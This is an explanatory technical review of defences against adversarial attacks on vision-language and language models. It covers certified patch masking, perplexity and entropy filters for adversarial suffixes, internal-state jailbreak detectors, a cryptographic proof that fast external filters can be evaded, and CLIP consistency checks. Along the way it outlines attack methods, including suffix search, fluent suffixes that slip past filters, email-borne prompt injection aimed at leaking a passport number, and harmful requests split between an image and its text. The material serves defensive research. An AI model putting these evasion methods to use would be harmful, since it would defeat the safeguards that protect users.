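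SpaNN was tested on a mix of clean images and images attacked with a natural-looking patch that was not in its training data. Its accuracy on attacks that fooled the object detector was 90%, compared with 88% for Themis, 69% for Jedi and 66% for NAPGuard. When patches were designed to evade SpaNN, its detection rate fell, but the patches' ability to hide people fell faster. The same patches also evaded Themis and Jedi more often than those defences' original papers had reported for informed attackers. The results for SpaNN are encouraging, but the test with evasive patches covered only one attack method on one old object detector, YOLOv2.

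### Masking with a guarantee

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against patches without relying on what they look like. A blank mask that covers the whole patch stops it from affecting the model. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries masks all over the image.

The masks have to leave no gaps. Suppose a square mask of width m moves across the image in steps of s pixels. Some position will completely cover any square patch of width p as long as

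m ≥ p + s − 1

For a 32-pixel patch, which is 2% of a 224-by-224 image, six positions in each direction require steps of 33 pixels and a mask 64 pixels wide. That makes 36 masks, each four times the area of the patch. PatchCleanser uses them in two rounds:

1. It classifies the image under each mask separately. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, leaves it in place, and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the two-mask labels agree, it returns that label.
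3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a dog as a cat. Most of PatchCleanser's masks leave at least part of the patch visible, so the label is still "cat". One mask covers the patch, and the label becomes "dog". Adding any second mask to that image still gives "dog", so PatchCleanser returns "dog". An attacker might make a different mask produce "fox". But when PatchCleanser adds second masks to that image, one of them covers the patch and gives "dog". The labels then disagree, so PatchCleanser discards "fox".

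Xiang and colleagues prove that if the classifier labels the clean version of an image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch within the size limit can change PatchCleanser's answer on that image. Step 1 can't return a wrong label, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one. Step 2 can't either, because whatever the first mask is, one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the right label is in the minority and passes every second-round test, so PatchCleanser returns it before reaching step 3.

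This proof doesn't depend on the patch's content, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the whole defence. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean photos correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier undefended. The guarantee covered 62.1% of photos for a square patch occupying 2% of the image. Checking whether the guarantee covers a photo requires the correct label, so the rate can be measured on a labelled test set, but a user can't tell whether a new photo is protected.

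PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. A faster version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but its guarantee covered only 44.3% of images. If nearly all the first-round labels differ, the second round can bring the total to about 1,300 classifier runs.

An operator who only wants an alarm can stop after the first round and flag any disagreement. An earlier defence, Minority Reports, works on this principle. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, its guarantee covered up to 74.3% of photos, although it lost some clean accuracy. An attacker can still make the defence reject every image that contains a patch, which may be enough to disable a system with no human to take over.

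Defences with guarantees can also perform worse in practice than those without. Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker, which has a guarantee and uses masking to protect object detectors. Against the T-SEA patch on one model, it reached 69% precision, while the best defence without a guarantee reached 87%.

### Unknown sizes and free-text answers

PatchCleanser needs an upper limit on the patch's size. If the real patch is larger, there may be no mask that covers it, and the proof fails. A higher limit is safer but requires larger masks, which hide more of the picture. The guarantee covered 46.1% of ImageNet photos for patches 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for patches 112 pixels wide. Dutta and Zhang's patches were 84 pixels wide, so even with the limit set to that size, the guarantee would cover only between a fifth and a half of photos.

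The guarantee also covers fewer photos when the same area is split between two patches. In a sample of 500, it covered 63.2% against one patch filling 2% of the image and 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, because the defense then has to apply masks in pairs.

Free-text answers raise a different problem because the agreement rule checks whether labels match, and a VLM may describe the same scene in different words each time a mask moves. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give an image several labels, but those labels still come from a fixed list.

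*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar difficulty in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Two different movements can be equally good, so requiring exact agreement is too strict. The method measures how much each pair of masks changes the robot's movements without an attack, then sets a tolerance that at most a chosen share of clean runs would exceed. When the check passes, the robot's movement is guaranteed to be within that tolerance of one the model produces with the patch covered. The method still needs a maximum patch size.

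Applying this to a VLM would require a reliable measure of the distance between two answers. The measure should place "the light is red" far from "the light is green", which differ by one word but matter to a driver, and should treat two good descriptions of a street as close even if they share hardly any words. A mask may also hide what the user is asking about. If the question is about the text on a small sign, a mask that covers the sign removes the answer, and the outputs disagree even when nobody has attacked the image. The model also has to write dozens of answers instead of one, which takes more computation.

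### Random masking and voting for VLMs

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and object detectors. Research on patches against VLMs is scattered. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called SmoothVLM, yet *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes the subject as uninvestigated.

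Sun and colleagues studied patches that make a VLM produce content the attacker has chosen. Some of the patches made the image's vectors resemble those of a target picture, such as a photo of a weapon. Others directly raised the probability of a particular harmful text. The researchers collected 300 images whose attacks all succeeded against the undefended model, then damaged the patches at random. Setting enough of a patch's pixels to zero cut the success rate from 100% to around 5%.

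A defender doesn't know where the patch is, so SmoothVLM masks random pixels across the whole image. It creates up to ten copies, each with a different 5% to 20% of the pixels masked, and the VLM responds to each copy. A language model then judges whether each response achieves the attacker's goal, and SmoothVLM returns one of the responses that match the majority judgement.

With enough copies and masking, attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time. Light masking with few copies was noticeably less effective. Between 67.3% and 95% of the answers recovered the meaning of the answer to the original image.

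Voting helps only if masking usually defeats the patch. Let α be the chance that it does so in a single copy. With N copies, an odd number to avoid ties, the chance that the vote goes the right way is

Σ C(N, k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. With nine copies and α = 80%, the vote is right 98% of the time. With α = 40%, it is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy.

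Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM certifiable, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about α that they support by experiment. They assume that changing a certain share of the patch's pixels almost always breaks the attack, and that masking the rest of the image does little to help the attacker. PatchCleanser removes the patch completely, so its proof doesn't need these assumptions. SmoothVLM doesn't need to know the patch's exact size, although Sun and colleagues limit their claim to patches of "reasonable sizes".

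The judge, as Sun and colleagues define it, raises a more practical concern because it compares each answer with the attacker's target text, which a real defender would not have. A general test for harmful content could replace it when the attacker wants a harmful answer, but such a test wouldn't catch a patch that makes the model describe a red light as green.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the masking and averaged over random masks while optimizing the patch, much as Brown and colleagues had averaged over rotations and locations. The attack almost always failed. They argue that a VLM is harder to attack this way than a classifier because the patch has to control hundreds of image vectors or a long sequence of words. Their search ran for 8,000 steps, about 50 minutes on one graphics processor. They estimate that a proper attempt on the harmful-text attack would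 take at least ten times as much computation as an ordinary one, which a determined attacker could manage. They also acknowledge that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to perturbations spread across the whole image.

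## Why do text filters miss adversarial suffixes, and what changes when the attack is in an image?

The first adversarial suffixes were much easier to detect than perturbed images because they looked like nonsense. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced the method that made suffixes widely known. A program adds filler text to a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to start its reply by agreeing. The search ran on open models, but the suffixes it found also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

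That objective doesn't reward readable text. Open models of the time typically had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, so a search that ignores readability will almost certainly end on one that no person would write.

### Perplexity filters

Language models predict text, so they can also measure how unexpected a text is. The usual measure is perplexity:

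PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ), summed over i = 1 to t

Here t is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Suppose a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50. Their product is 1/1,000, and its cube root is 1/10, so the perplexity is 10. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of ten equally likely options.

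A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) made 1,407 attack prompts with Zou and colleagues' method and scored them with GPT-2, a small early language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters on five open chat models. They set the filter threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without a suffix. At most 1% of the prompts with suffixes passed the filter.

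A long prompt can hide a short suffix because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens. If 80 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt scores only about 60. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short chunks separately and flagging the prompt if any chunk scores too high.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and added perplexity to the search objective. With enough weight on perplexity, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about one in five passed the windowed one. Any more weight made the suffixes ineffective as attacks. Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to 10 raised the share that passed the windowed filter to about a third. The researchers concluded that the search methods available then could not easily make a suffix both effective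 and fluent, and left open whether better methods would.

### Readable suffixes and unusual innocent text

Better methods soon appeared. Some build the suffix one token at a time and favour natural wording, while others train a second language model to write it.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper from Google, reports a test of a perplexity filter against instructions hidden in an email. The instructions were meant to make Gemini 1.5 send the user's passport number to the attacker. When set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 69% to 75% of the attacks that used random-looking tokens and none of those written in ordinary sentences.

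Innocent text can also have a high perplexity. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045. The extra letter puts the sentence above the best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas' data, which was almost exactly 1,000. They also found that some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were most common in short prompts that contained code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English.

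Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues' whole-prompt filter flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed one flagged 9%.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced this problem by training a classifier on length as well as perplexity, since a suffix makes a prompt longer and the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity are often very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in their test set, but it missed all 23 jailbreaks written by hand, because those read like normal prose.

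In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tried to detect suffixes when perplexity no longer helps. They collected 1,012 attacks from five methods, several of which aim for fluency, and chose 1,012 innocent prompts with a similar spread of perplexity. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 46% to 51% across six open models, no better than guessing. Matching the prompts on perplexity largely guarantees that result, so it doesn't predict performance on ordinary traffic. The best windowed filter for each model reached 77% to 91%.

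Their own detector tracks entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about the next token. It uses the developer's fixed instructions to the model as a baseline, then calculates how far the entropy Hₜ at each token of the user's prompt lies above or below it:

Zₜ = (Hₜ − m) / s
Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ), starting from W₀ = 0

where m is the median entropy in the developer's instructions and s measures its spread. The detector raises an alarm when W passes a threshold. For example, if Z takes the values 0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, then W goes 0.5, 0, 0.3, 1.5, 2.4 and 3.5. A single odd word has little effect, but a run of slightly odd ones adds up.

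The detector's AUROC was 82% to 91%. It beat the best windowed filter on four models, tied on one and lost on one. Accumulating evidence along the prompt mattered more than the choice of entropy. On one model, applying the same running total to the probabilities used to compute perplexity gave 92%, compared with the detector's 88%. So those probabilities contain evidence of fluent attacks, but averaging them over the whole prompt hides it.

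Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may learn to write suffixes that avoid the shift in entropy. They suggest using the detector to choose which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. In a simulated stream of 17,297 prompts, this cut calls to that classifier by 34% to 42% without making the combined system noticeably less accurate.

Google's researchers had more success with a classifier that checks whether the action Gemini is about to take makes sense given the user's request, without reading the suspicious email. If the user wanted a summary, an attempt to send an email is suspicious, however natural the hidden instruction sounds. On Gemini 2.0, attacks adapted to this defence succeeded at most 3% of the time, compared with 62% to 75% for attacks adapted to a perplexity filter. The classifier works less well when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. For example,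 if the user asks Gemini to forward some emails, forwarding them to the wrong person may look plausible.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 text defences they tested.

### Why an image gives the attacker more room

Early text filters offered some protection because it was hard to make a suffix both effective and fluent. Defenders have much less protection with images, because an attacker can adjust many more values, and in small steps.

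| | Suffix of 20 tokens | Photo of 224 by 224 pixels, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | 20 tokens | 150,528 colour values |
| Options for each | About 32,000 separate tokens | Up to 17 neighbouring values |
| Possible versions | A number with about 90 digits | A number with up to about 185,000 digits |
| What a person notices | Extra text | Usually little or nothing |

Being able to change an image in small steps helps the attacker at least as much as the number of options does. A slight increase in one colour value usually has a slight effect on the model's output, and the attacker can work out which way to move every value in the image with a single calculation. The same calculation is only a rough guide to swapping whole tokens, so an attacker working with text has to try many swaps to find ones that work.

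Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate that searching for a suffix takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacking an image. Zou and colleagues' search ran the models 513,000 times, whereas one to five gradient calculations can be enough for an image. This difference is also why researchers jailbroke chatbots with optimized images before they could do so reliably with optimized text. Before Zou and colleagues' paper, some researchers had reported that automatic searches for text attacks were unreliable.

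A filter on the image would also need a score that separates normal photos from abnormal ones, but no image score is as reliable as perplexity is for detecting gibberish text. The closest equivalent is the likelihood that a generative model assigns to an image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10's photos of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photos of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

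Newer methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) calls likelihood-based models "surprisingly brittle" at this task. It reports better results with a new model and a test that flags unusually high or low likelihoods. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, distorts each image more the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar ones. Such a set would be hard to assemble for a general chatbot because its users upload almost anything.

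These experiments used entirely unfamiliar images, so they don't directly measure how well likelihood detects a perturbation. A perturbation is probably harder to detect, because it leaves the subject of the photo unchanged. Ordinary photos also contain camera noise and fine texture that no model can predict exactly, and a change of a few steps per colour value can blend in with them.

### Images as suffixes, and attacks split in two

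A suffix works by changing the model's predictions about how its reply should begin. A perturbed image can change the same predictions because a VLM processes image vectors and word vectors in one sequence. The attacker also has more freedom with an image, because an image vector doesn't have to match any word in the vocabulary. The typed request can stay short and fluent, so a perplexity filter on the text has nothing unusual to flag.

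An attacker can also divide a harmful request between the image and the text. For example, someone might upload a photo of a hand grenade and ask, "How do I make this at home?" The question would be harmless with a photo of a loaf of bread, and the photo would be harmless with the question "Which museum has one of these?" A system that screens the image and the text separately can block the first request only by flagging the photo or the question, so it will also block at least one of the harmless requests.

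Real attacks often disguise the image and text halves further, so a detector has to judge what the two mean together. CLIP scores only how well the text matches the image.

### Detecting jailbreaks from a model's internal states

The VLM combines the image and the text, so its internal states may show that a request is harmful even when neither looks harmful on its own. Liang, Xu and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (October 2025). They trained it without any examples of attacks so that it would not simply learn to recognize familiar ones.

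The detector has two parts. The first is a set of simple classifiers, one for each layer of the VLM. Each takes that layer's internal state e and estimates the probability that the VLM treats the input as unsafe:

C(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues trained the weights w and b on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe questions. The safe questions came from GQA, a collection of everyday questions about images, and the unsafe ones from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. An image generator made a matching picture for each question. The researchers kept only the layers whose classifiers were at least 90% accurate, so each input gets a short list of scores.

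The second part is an autoencoder, a small network that compresses this list and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained it only on safe inputs, 320 in total, so it learned how safe scores usually vary from layer to layer. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns less accurately, so the detector uses the reconstruction error as its suspicion score. Jailbreaks tend to produce unfamiliar patterns because they change the VLM's final answer but leave signs of the harmful request in earlier layers.

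Liang and colleagues tested the detector on three VLMs (LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM) and five kinds of attack. They compared the attacks separately with 400 clean inputs from each of two general tests of image understanding, SEED-Bench and MM-Vet2. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three models.

| Attack | How it works | AUROC with SEED-Bench | AUROC with MM-Vet2 |
|---|---|---|---|
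| MML | Disguises a request so that the model must combine image and text to recover it | 100% | 89–97% |
| JOOD | Transforms the input into an unfamiliar form | 99.97–99.99% | 96–99% |
| HADES | Combines specially constructed images with perturbations | 100% | Over 99% |
| VAJM | Perturbs the image | 100% | Over 99% |
| UMK | Perturbs the image and adds optimized text before the request | 100% | 97–99% |

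These results are far better than those of earlier detectors. HiddenDetect, which also uses internal states, scored between 34% and nearly 100% in the SEED-Bench tests. Liang and colleagues' detector also caught at least 99.8% of each kind of attack at a 1% false-positive rate.

The near-perfect scores depend partly on which clean images the researchers used. On LLaVA, the average reconstruction error was about 0.01 for SEED-Bench and 0.107 for MM-Vet2. Liang and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.075 for LLaVA, which is below the MM-Vet2 average. Given the largest error they report, 0.75, the detector must flag at least about 5% of the harmless MM-Vet2 inputs, and the true share is probably much higher. Innocent questions about sensitive subjects, such as a locksmith's question about locks, might cause more false alarms, but neither clean set focuses on them.

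All five attacks are also meant to elicit a harmful answer. The detector checks for signs of a harmful request, so it may well miss attacks that only make the model give a false description.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge they did not test attacks designed to manipulate the internal states. The classifiers and the autoencoder are simple functions, so an attacker with full access could add them to the search objective, as Carlini and Wagner did with earlier image detectors. Evasion would be harder without that access.

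### A limit on filters outside the model

Readable suffixes make attacks look more like normal prompts. In July 2025, Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, attacks can resemble normal prompts so closely that no fast filter can tell them apart. Their proof relies on cryptography, whereas Tramèr's theorem compares detectors with classifiers.

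The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The proof uses a version based on repeated squaring. As a small example, squaring 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16.

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can use a shortcut to find the remainder when 2 is squared ten times and the result is divided by 77. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut is still quick with huge primes and far more squarings, but nobody knows a fast method without the primes. Cryptographers have long believed that none exists, although they haven't proved it.

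The proof then constructs an attack and a model that responds to it:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution to encrypt a harmful request. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits.
2. A language model normally writes by choosing at random among likely tokens. The attacker takes a model that writes innocent prompts and replaces its random choices with these bits. The result is a fluent prompt that looks innocent.
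3. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If it finds no hidden request, it answers the prompt normally.

A filter that runs much faster than the target model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, the attack prompts have almost exactly the same statistics as innocent ones, so neither perplexity nor any other score the filter could calculate can tell them apart. If the model's running time is roughly t, the theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than tᵋ, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. It does not cover a filter that is merely ten times faster.

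Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, which in practice means any efficient filter. They use more standard cryptographic assumptions, that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist, but they require the model either to share a secret key with the attacker or to publish a key for encrypting requests. A fourth theorem describes a model whose harmful answers can't be distinguished from safe ones, even by a filter that runs for longer than the model. It relies on an artificial definition of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check directly.

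All four theorems show that such models exist, and the first shows how to turn any ordinary model into one, but none shows that ordinary models already have this weakness. Ball and colleagues accept that their models may behave in contrived ways, and developers don't normally build chatbots that search a user's word choices for encrypted messages. A filter may therefore work well on a particular model.

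The main theorem rules out a fast external filter that is guaranteed to work on every model, including one that the operator has no reason to trust. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but for ordinary models this is a prediction that the theorems don't prove.

The main theorem also doesn't apply to detectors that use the model's internal states, such as Liang and colleagues'. By the time the model answers a hidden request, it has solved the puzzle and decrypted the text, so the request is somewhere in its internal states, though the detector would still have to recognize it.

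## How does a CLIP or ALIGN consistency check work, and how much does it catch?

CLIP and ALIGN learned to match pictures with their captions, so they can score how well any image fits any text. A consistency check uses that score to look for attacks. If an attack makes a VLM describe a photo of a beach as a city street, the photo and the description should get a low score, unless the altered pixels also mislead the CLIP or ALIGN encoder.

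### Training on matching pairs

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow because people describe similar pictures in such different ways. They switched to the easier task of matching the pictures in a batch to their captions.

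Call a picture's vector, or embedding, x and a caption's y. Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is simply the dot product x · y. A batch of N pairs gives an N-by-N grid of scores, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, published a grid of this kind for ten famous paintings and their titles, scored by a trained CLIP model. This is part of it:

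| Title (with the artist's name) | Image of the *Mona Lisa* | Image of *The Last Supper* | Image of *Girl with a Pearl Earring* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mona Lisa* | **0.32** | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| *The Last Supper* | 0.16 | **0.28** | 0.10 |
| *Girl with a Pearl Earring* | 0.19 | 0.10 | **0.29** |

Training raises the scores on the diagonal relative to the others. The loss for matching pictures to captions is

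L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / T) ]

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for picture i. A second loss does the same for matching captions to pictures, and CLIP's training minimizes the average of the two. The temperature T controls how much a small difference in score changes the probability. CLIP learned T during training, and it ended at 1/100, according to *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

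At that temperature, the *Mona Lisa*'s scores of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.19 become 32, 16 and 19 before the exponential. A lead of 0.13 is then enough to give its own title a probability of over 99.999%. Real batches are much harder. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time, which gives more than a billion wrong combinations.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, trained ALIGN with essentially the same loss as CLIP and batches of 16,384. The main difference is the data. Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 chosen words and phrases. Jia, Yang and colleagues took 1.8 billion images with their alt-text, the short description that web pages attach to an image, and filtered them only lightly. For example, they dropped texts shared by more than ten images and texts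 with fewer than 3 or more than 20 words, but kept captions such as "file london barge race 2 jpg".

The larger quantity of data made up for the noise. On Flickr30K, a standard set of captioned photos, ALIGN ranked a correct caption first for 88.6% of test images and CLIP for 88.0%. On the larger COCO test of 5,000 images, both did so for only about 58%. A bigger pool contains more captions that nearly fit, and neither encoder reliably separates those from the correct ones.

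### From a score to an alarm

The check itself takes four steps:

1. Embed the image with the image encoder.
2. Embed the text with the text encoder.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity s of the two embeddings.
4. Flag the input if s < τ, where τ is a threshold chosen in advance.

In Freiberger and colleagues' full grid of paintings and titles, the ten true pairs score between 0.27 and 0.33, and the 90 false pairs score between 0.03 and 0.20, so a threshold of 0.25 separates the two groups. But the researchers picked these paintings because they are famous and hard to confuse, so scores for ordinary photos would overlap more. The same study found images with forged scores that were higher than the real paintings' scores on their own titles.

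The threshold has to suit the encoder. Dataset builders use the same check to discard web images whose text doesn't match, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) lists their settings. The threshold was 0.3 for the LAION-400M dataset and 0.28 for the English part of its successor. DataComp's builders kept the best-scoring 30% of their pairs, which meant a threshold of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. At 0.3, the check would flag eight of the ten genuine paintings.

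Published scores can also be on different scales. *CLIPScore* (2021), a method for grading captions, multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to make it easier to read. Some later papers leave the multiplication out, according to *Faster Diffusion* (2023), so a score of 0.75 in one paper may be equivalent to 0.3 in another.

### Choosing the text

An operator can compare the image with at least three different texts, and each comparison tests something different.

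| Text | What a low score suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A caption supplied with the image | The caption belongs to a different picture | The VLM's behaviour plays no part in the score |
| The VLM's answer | The VLM has misdescribed the picture | Answers such as "yes" or "three" don't describe a scene |
| The user's question | The question is about something else | Ordinary requests such as "Can you translate this?" may also score low |

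Only comparing the image with the VLM's answer directly tests for the first two attacker goals, a wrong description and one the attacker chose. The VLM has to run before this check, so the check can block a bad answer but can't keep the image from reaching the model. Comparing the image with the question would do little against the hand grenade request, because the dangerous question and the photo may well match.

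Long answers are hard to check because CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens and ALIGN was trained on texts of 20 words or fewer. VLMs often write several paragraphs, so the operator has to shorten the answer or split it up, and may lose the false sentence that the check should catch.

### The modality gap

The *Mona Lisa* scores only 0.32 with its own title, where a perfect match would score 1. Freiberger and colleagues, like others, attribute the low score to the modality gap, which means that images occupy one region of the embedding space and texts another. Liang, Zhang and colleagues, who first described the gap, embedded 5,000 photos and captions from COCO and found that the centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart. Two photos scored 0.47 with each other on average, higher than the *Mona Lisa* scores with its title, and two captions scored 0.51.

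For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between an image and a text is 2(1 − s). The average distance within the true pairs can't be less than the distance between the two centres, so the average score of a true pair can't exceed

1 − 0.82²/2 ≈ 0.66

The separation of the centres therefore explains a drop from 1 to 0.66, and something else must explain the rest.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason. The loss is almost zero once every true pair is closer together than all the wrong pairs, so training does very little to push a score of 0.32 any higher. In the small grid above, the *Mona Lisa* already gets a probability of over 99.999%, which a score of 1 would hardly improve.

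The same reasoning explains why training can leave the gap open. Suppose that every image vector has the value a in one particular direction and every text vector has the value b. Each score is then

x · y = ab + (the similarity in all other directions)

The term ab is the same for right and wrong captions, so it cancels out of the fraction in the loss. Chowers and colleagues prove that once the embeddings reach such a state, further training does not change that direction, provided the matching probabilities also balance in a certain way.

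Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang, Zhang and colleagues found that an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and that two untrained encoders produce different cones. That can't be the only cause, because when they removed the gap before training, it grew back from 0.04 to 0.75, compared with a final gap of 1.30 from an ordinary start. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the cones alone would not sustain the gap, and attribute it to the embeddings collapsing into fewer dimensions. Chowers and colleagues respond with simulations in which the gap survives without that collapse. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, while *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) traces it to captions that mention only part of what a picture contains.

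This disagreement doesn't matter for a detector, because a threshold of 0.25 works as well as one of 0.75 if true and false pairs separate cleanly around it. But the low scores do leave a narrow margin. The COCO figures imply an average score of about 0.15 between an image and an unrelated caption, which is only about 0.15 below the typical score for a good match.

Removing the gap between image and text embeddings improves some results and worsens others. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that the gap persists in both CLIP and SigLIP, and that 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centres lies along a single direction. Subtracting the images' average position in that direction changed 27% of the predicted labels and lowered classification accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. Subtracting the full average of each group raised accuracy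 by 2.5 points but made matching images with captions slightly less accurate. Chowers and colleagues report that closing the gap makes results more stable when the embeddings shift a little, without reducing accuracy. They tested this with random noise and reworded captions, which are much milder than an attack.

### Swapped captions and near misses

The check is good at finding text unrelated to the picture. In *LEMoN* (2024), plain CLIP similarity detected randomly swapped labels on CIFAR-10 photos with an AUROC of 97%.

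A CLIP consistency check does much worse when the wrong text is plausible. *NewsCLIPpings* (2021) is a dataset of news captions, some paired with a photo from a different story. It used CLIP to find photos that seemed to fit, so a caption about one politician's speech might come with a picture of another politician speaking. *Interpretable Detection of Out-of-Context Misinformation with Neural-Symbolic-Enhanced Large Multimodal Model* (2023) reports that a CLIP-based detector had an accuracy of 62.6% and an AUROC of 67% on this dataset. Using CLIP to choose the false pairs made the test especially hard for CLIP, but people also found it hard, averaging 66% accuracy.

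An attacker who chooses the false description can choose a plausible one. If the attack only made a VLM misread the name on a document or the colour of a traffic light, most of the description would still match the image, and the consistency score would probably change little.

### Checking a separate video classifier

The check has done well at guarding a different kind of model. Mumcu and Yilmaz, in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, used CLIP to protect classifiers that name the action in a video, such as swimming or playing the piano. Their detector, VLAD, works as follows:

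1. The classifier gives each possible action a probability. Call this list p.
2. CLIP scores 32 frames of the video against the name of every action, and VLAD averages the scores over the frames.
3. VLAD converts the averages into a second list of probabilities, q.
4. It measures how far the two lists disagree, and flags the video if the result is above a threshold set on clean videos.

The measure of disagreement is

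α = ½ · [ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ]

Suppose there are only two actions and the classifier gives them 90% and 10%. α is about 0.04 if CLIP gives them 80% and 20%, but about 1.25 if CLIP gives them 20% and 80%.

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested VLAD with four attacks on four classifiers, using videos of human actions from the large Kinetics-400 dataset. The average AUROC over the 16 combinations was 91%, and the lowest was 84%. The better of two earlier detectors averaged 65%. VLAD ran at 78 frames per second on an old graphics card, which is fast enough for live video.

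The 91% average comes from a version that treats the classifier's top choice as certain. With the original probabilities, the average was only 74%. Some attacks left the classifier unsure of its wrong answer, with an average probability as low as 6%, so the two lists disagreed less clearly.

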